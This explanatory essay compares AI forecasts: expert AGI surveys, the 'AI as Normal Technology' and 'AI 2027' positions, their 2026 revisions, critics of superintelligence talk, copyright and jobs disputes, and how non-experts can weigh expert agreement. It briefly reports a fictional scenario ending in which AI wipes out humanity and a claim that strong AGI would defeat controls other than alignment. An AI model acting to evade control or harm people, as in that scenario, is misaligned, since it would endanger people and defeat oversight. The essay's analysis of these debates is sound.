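The survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI system on sale to the public that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

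The 2050 figure is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance moves the date at which the odds are even to the late 2050s. The experts have also underestimated the pace of progress before, and may have done so again. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

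### Two pictures of the future

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world over decades, through people and institutions, and to remain a tool that people control.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of AI into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A model might learn to read scans very well this year, but a hospital still needs software that works with its records, staff who know when to overrule the model, and rules about who is liable for a missed tumour.

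On the view that AI is a normal technology, a new model's abilities are weak evidence of how soon life will change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told readers who had been won over by GPT-5's disappointing release that they might not have understood the thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't put anyone off it either. This is consistent, but it means that only slow-moving evidence about how people use AI can prove the view wrong.

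Their case about safety is separate. They think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that society should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Slow adoption doesn't help here, since attackers can use a new model without waiting for an institution to approve it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), but they argue that restricting models would gain only a few months before similar ones became widely available. They would rather help hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their own systems. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, accepts their view of jobs but rejects their view of safety, and these two positions are consistent.

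*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains AI mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026, its researchers improve their methods 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and by January 2027, three times as fast. Over that year, the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The story has one ending in which people slow down and keep control, and another in which they race ahead and AI wipes them out.

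Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but expected it somewhat later on average. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future, and were surprised not to find one. That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the magazine *Asterisk*. They used "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do from a computer, only faster and more cheaply. Both teams thought AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came within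 ten years.

| Question | Both teams | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | AI may soon beat experts on most existing tests | Progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research | Strong AGI needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| Spread through the economy | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will soon matter more than any earlier technology | It will spread gradually, and people will still be better at many jobs in 50 years |
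| Reliability | In 2029, AI may still fail to book a flight properly | Developers will probably fix such failures within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| Control | Alignment is unsolved, and today's AI must not run critical systems | Strong AGI will defeat other controls, so alignment is essential | Other controls can help to manage AI's effects |

They also agreed that companies should publish their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

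In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) notes that people who expect superintelligence soon make claims both about where AI is heading and about how fast and how far it will go. This distinction is useful in such disputes because a reader can accept the direction and doubt the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two positions risks inconsistency, because each rests on its own account of how technology changes society. Their warning about the causes of change is fair, but a person can be unsure which account is right without being inconsistent.

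### How they revised their views in 2026

Kokotajlo's team shortened its forecasts three times in 2026, though only slightly in August. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team made a bigger change on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of their story. All of them now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows progress, a company will have AI researchers in 2027 that are good enough to replace all its human ones.

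METR considered anything from 1.3 to three times the old pace plausible. Still, the two teams now seem to have a near-term disagreement, which they could not find in 2025, and it may soon be clear who was right.

Narayanan's views have changed less. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July 2026, he said his framework would hold "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Later, commenting on Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was leading, he wrote that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

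The disagreement is partly about whether AI will take over all the work in a research project. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, and AI can do 80 of those hours ten times as fast. The project then takes 28 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 hours would limit the gain to five times. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to take over those 20 hours as well. Narayanan expects people to keep them because the work is hard to specify, and thinks they should keep them to stay in control. He wants governments to regulate any process in which AI improves itself without people.

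### Benefits soon and harms now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a biophysicist by training, is more hopeful than either team. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that within five to ten years of its arrival, powerful AI could deliver the medical progress that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner, designing experiments and inventing better tools. He also listed obstacles, including slow experiments, scarce data and clinical trials. That makes his case more careful than most promises about AI, but he runs a company that sells it. He also warns that AI could be disastrous.

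Some of the best-informed critics study harm that AI is already doing. Someone can think this harm matters a great deal without having an opinion about superintelligence. In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that classified people in photographs as men or women. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two years later, police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software matched his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter.

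Other critics reject superintelligence outright. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote in September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build such a machine and that talk of AI improving itself lets people avoid the technical questions. METR's estimate two months later doesn't prove him wrong about superintelligence, but it makes self-improvement harder to dismiss as talk. Narayanan and Kapoor have critics on this side too, including Audrey Watters (2026), who rejects their label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

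### What forums argue about

| Subject | Common forum version | Informed version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | The newest model proves that AI is finished, or unstoppable | Will AI that does research keep making research faster? |
| Spread and distribution | AI will take everybody's job, or nobody's | How quickly will employers change, and who will get the gains? |
| Creative work | AI art is theft | When must a company ask or pay to train on someone's work? |
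| Reliability | AI output is "slop" | How often does AI fail at real work, and can people catch the errors? |
| Water | Every prompt uses a bottle | Can this town's supply support this data centre? |
| Control | Critics are "doomers" and supporters are "AI bros" | Can people control AI whose goals they cannot verify? |

Forum users sometimes ask the same questions as informed critics and supporters, who sometimes insult each other too. Apart from the insults, most forum topics are simpler forms of a real dispute.

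Copyright is one example. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against companies that had trained language models on books without permission. William Alsup found that the training was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without consent, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence, but he thought that training would often be unlawful if it let a company flood the market with competing works. An illustrator who complains about both theft and slop is therefore close to a serious legal argument, although the word "theft" doesn't distinguish between copying a book, learning from it and putting its author out of business.

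Informed critics and supporters disagree about jobs mainly over what happens to workers once AI can do a task. Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor partly because American unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Kokotajlo's team agrees that, before strong AGI, people who lose one task to AI will probably be able to switch to another, but it expects that to stop when there is nothing left that people do better. A low unemployment rate in 2026 fits both views. It also doesn't show who gains, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI, as a normal technology, to bring some of the usual inequality.

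### Choosing between experts

A reader who can't check any of this still has to decide whom to believe. In a 2001 paper on trusting experts, Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence novices can use: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests, their track records and the agreement of other experts. A receptionist wondering whether to retrain could use all five to judge whether AI is likely to transform work within a few years, as Kokotajlo's team expects, or over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

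Goldman thought novices who cannot follow an argument may still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the five people behind *AI 2027*, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them. He treats AI improving itself as the central question, while they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Goldman's test would favor Alexander, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence that he was right. Alexander had also rewritten *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, and vivid details can make a story seem more likely than it is, even though each one is another thing that could turn out differently.

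The receptionist can use credentials to discount a stranger on TikTok, but not to choose between these two teams. Narayanan is a professor of computer science. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND. None of this makes any of them an expert on how quickly offices will reorganise around a new technology, and nobody is an expert on what superintelligence would do.

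People's interests don't settle whom to believe either. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project on Astral Codex Ten, a member of the team works for an investment firm that bought an early stake in Anthropic. On the other hand, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, so they would find it awkward to abandon the thesis now. Motives like these are a reason to check what somebody says, but if the receptionist rejected everyone who had one, she would have nobody left to ask.

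Goldman considered track records perhaps the novice's best evidence. People who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on time. By this test, Kokotajlo's team does well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. The team graded its own predictions, but it had published them in advance and reported that they were too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to score because they gave no probabilities and decline to write dated scenarios.

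A good forecasting record in one subject may not carry over to another. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he has conceded to them that he mostly got the direction of its effects on society wrong. The receptionist is asking about effects on society. Superforecasters have excellent records on world events, but by Todd's count they were among the worst at predicting AI.

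### When experts agree

The receptionist can easily count the experts who agree with a statement, but a long list of names doesn't show that they share a forecast. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes a statement called "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed in July 2026. It was four sentences long, short enough for people who disagree about nearly everything else to sign.

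Goldman's main warning was about experts who follow one another. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then an expert who is right 80% of the time asserts it. The odds are now four to one in its favour. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view independently, the odds rise to sixteen to one, but they stay at four to one if the second expert would have repeated whatever the first said.

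| How the second expert reached the same view | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Odds after both | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise checks | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always checks independently | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |

What counts is how much likelier the second expert is to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

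AI forecasters' predictions are not independent, though the forecasters are not simply copying one another. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks when well-known forecasters expect AGI. Only one of them, Todd, moved his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same new models, but if those models were misleading evidence, all their new dates will be wrong.

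Kokotajlo's forecasts illustrate the problem. In August he was struck that three methods of predicting when the automated coder would arrive had "independently" given almost the same date. But the same few people had guessed the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. For one input, Kokotajlo had also partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher. He disclosed all this, which few forecasters do, so a careful reader can give the agreement less weight than if the methods had been fully independent.

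The November forecast has the same weakness. Six people signed it, and METR's estimate prompted the change. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for correlated reports counts their six opinions as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2 independent ones. A seventh forecaster who had read the same estimate would add almost nothing, while an outsider who had measured the speed of research at another company would add much more, even if she had never made a forecast.

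Agreement between opponents is also stronger evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not want to copy Kokotajlo's team. Their joint statement is a good place for the receptionist to start. On some matters, such as whether to let today's AI run anything critical, she may not need to choose between them. But opponents can share a mistake. Both teams thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science on its own. Six months after they published that, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős.
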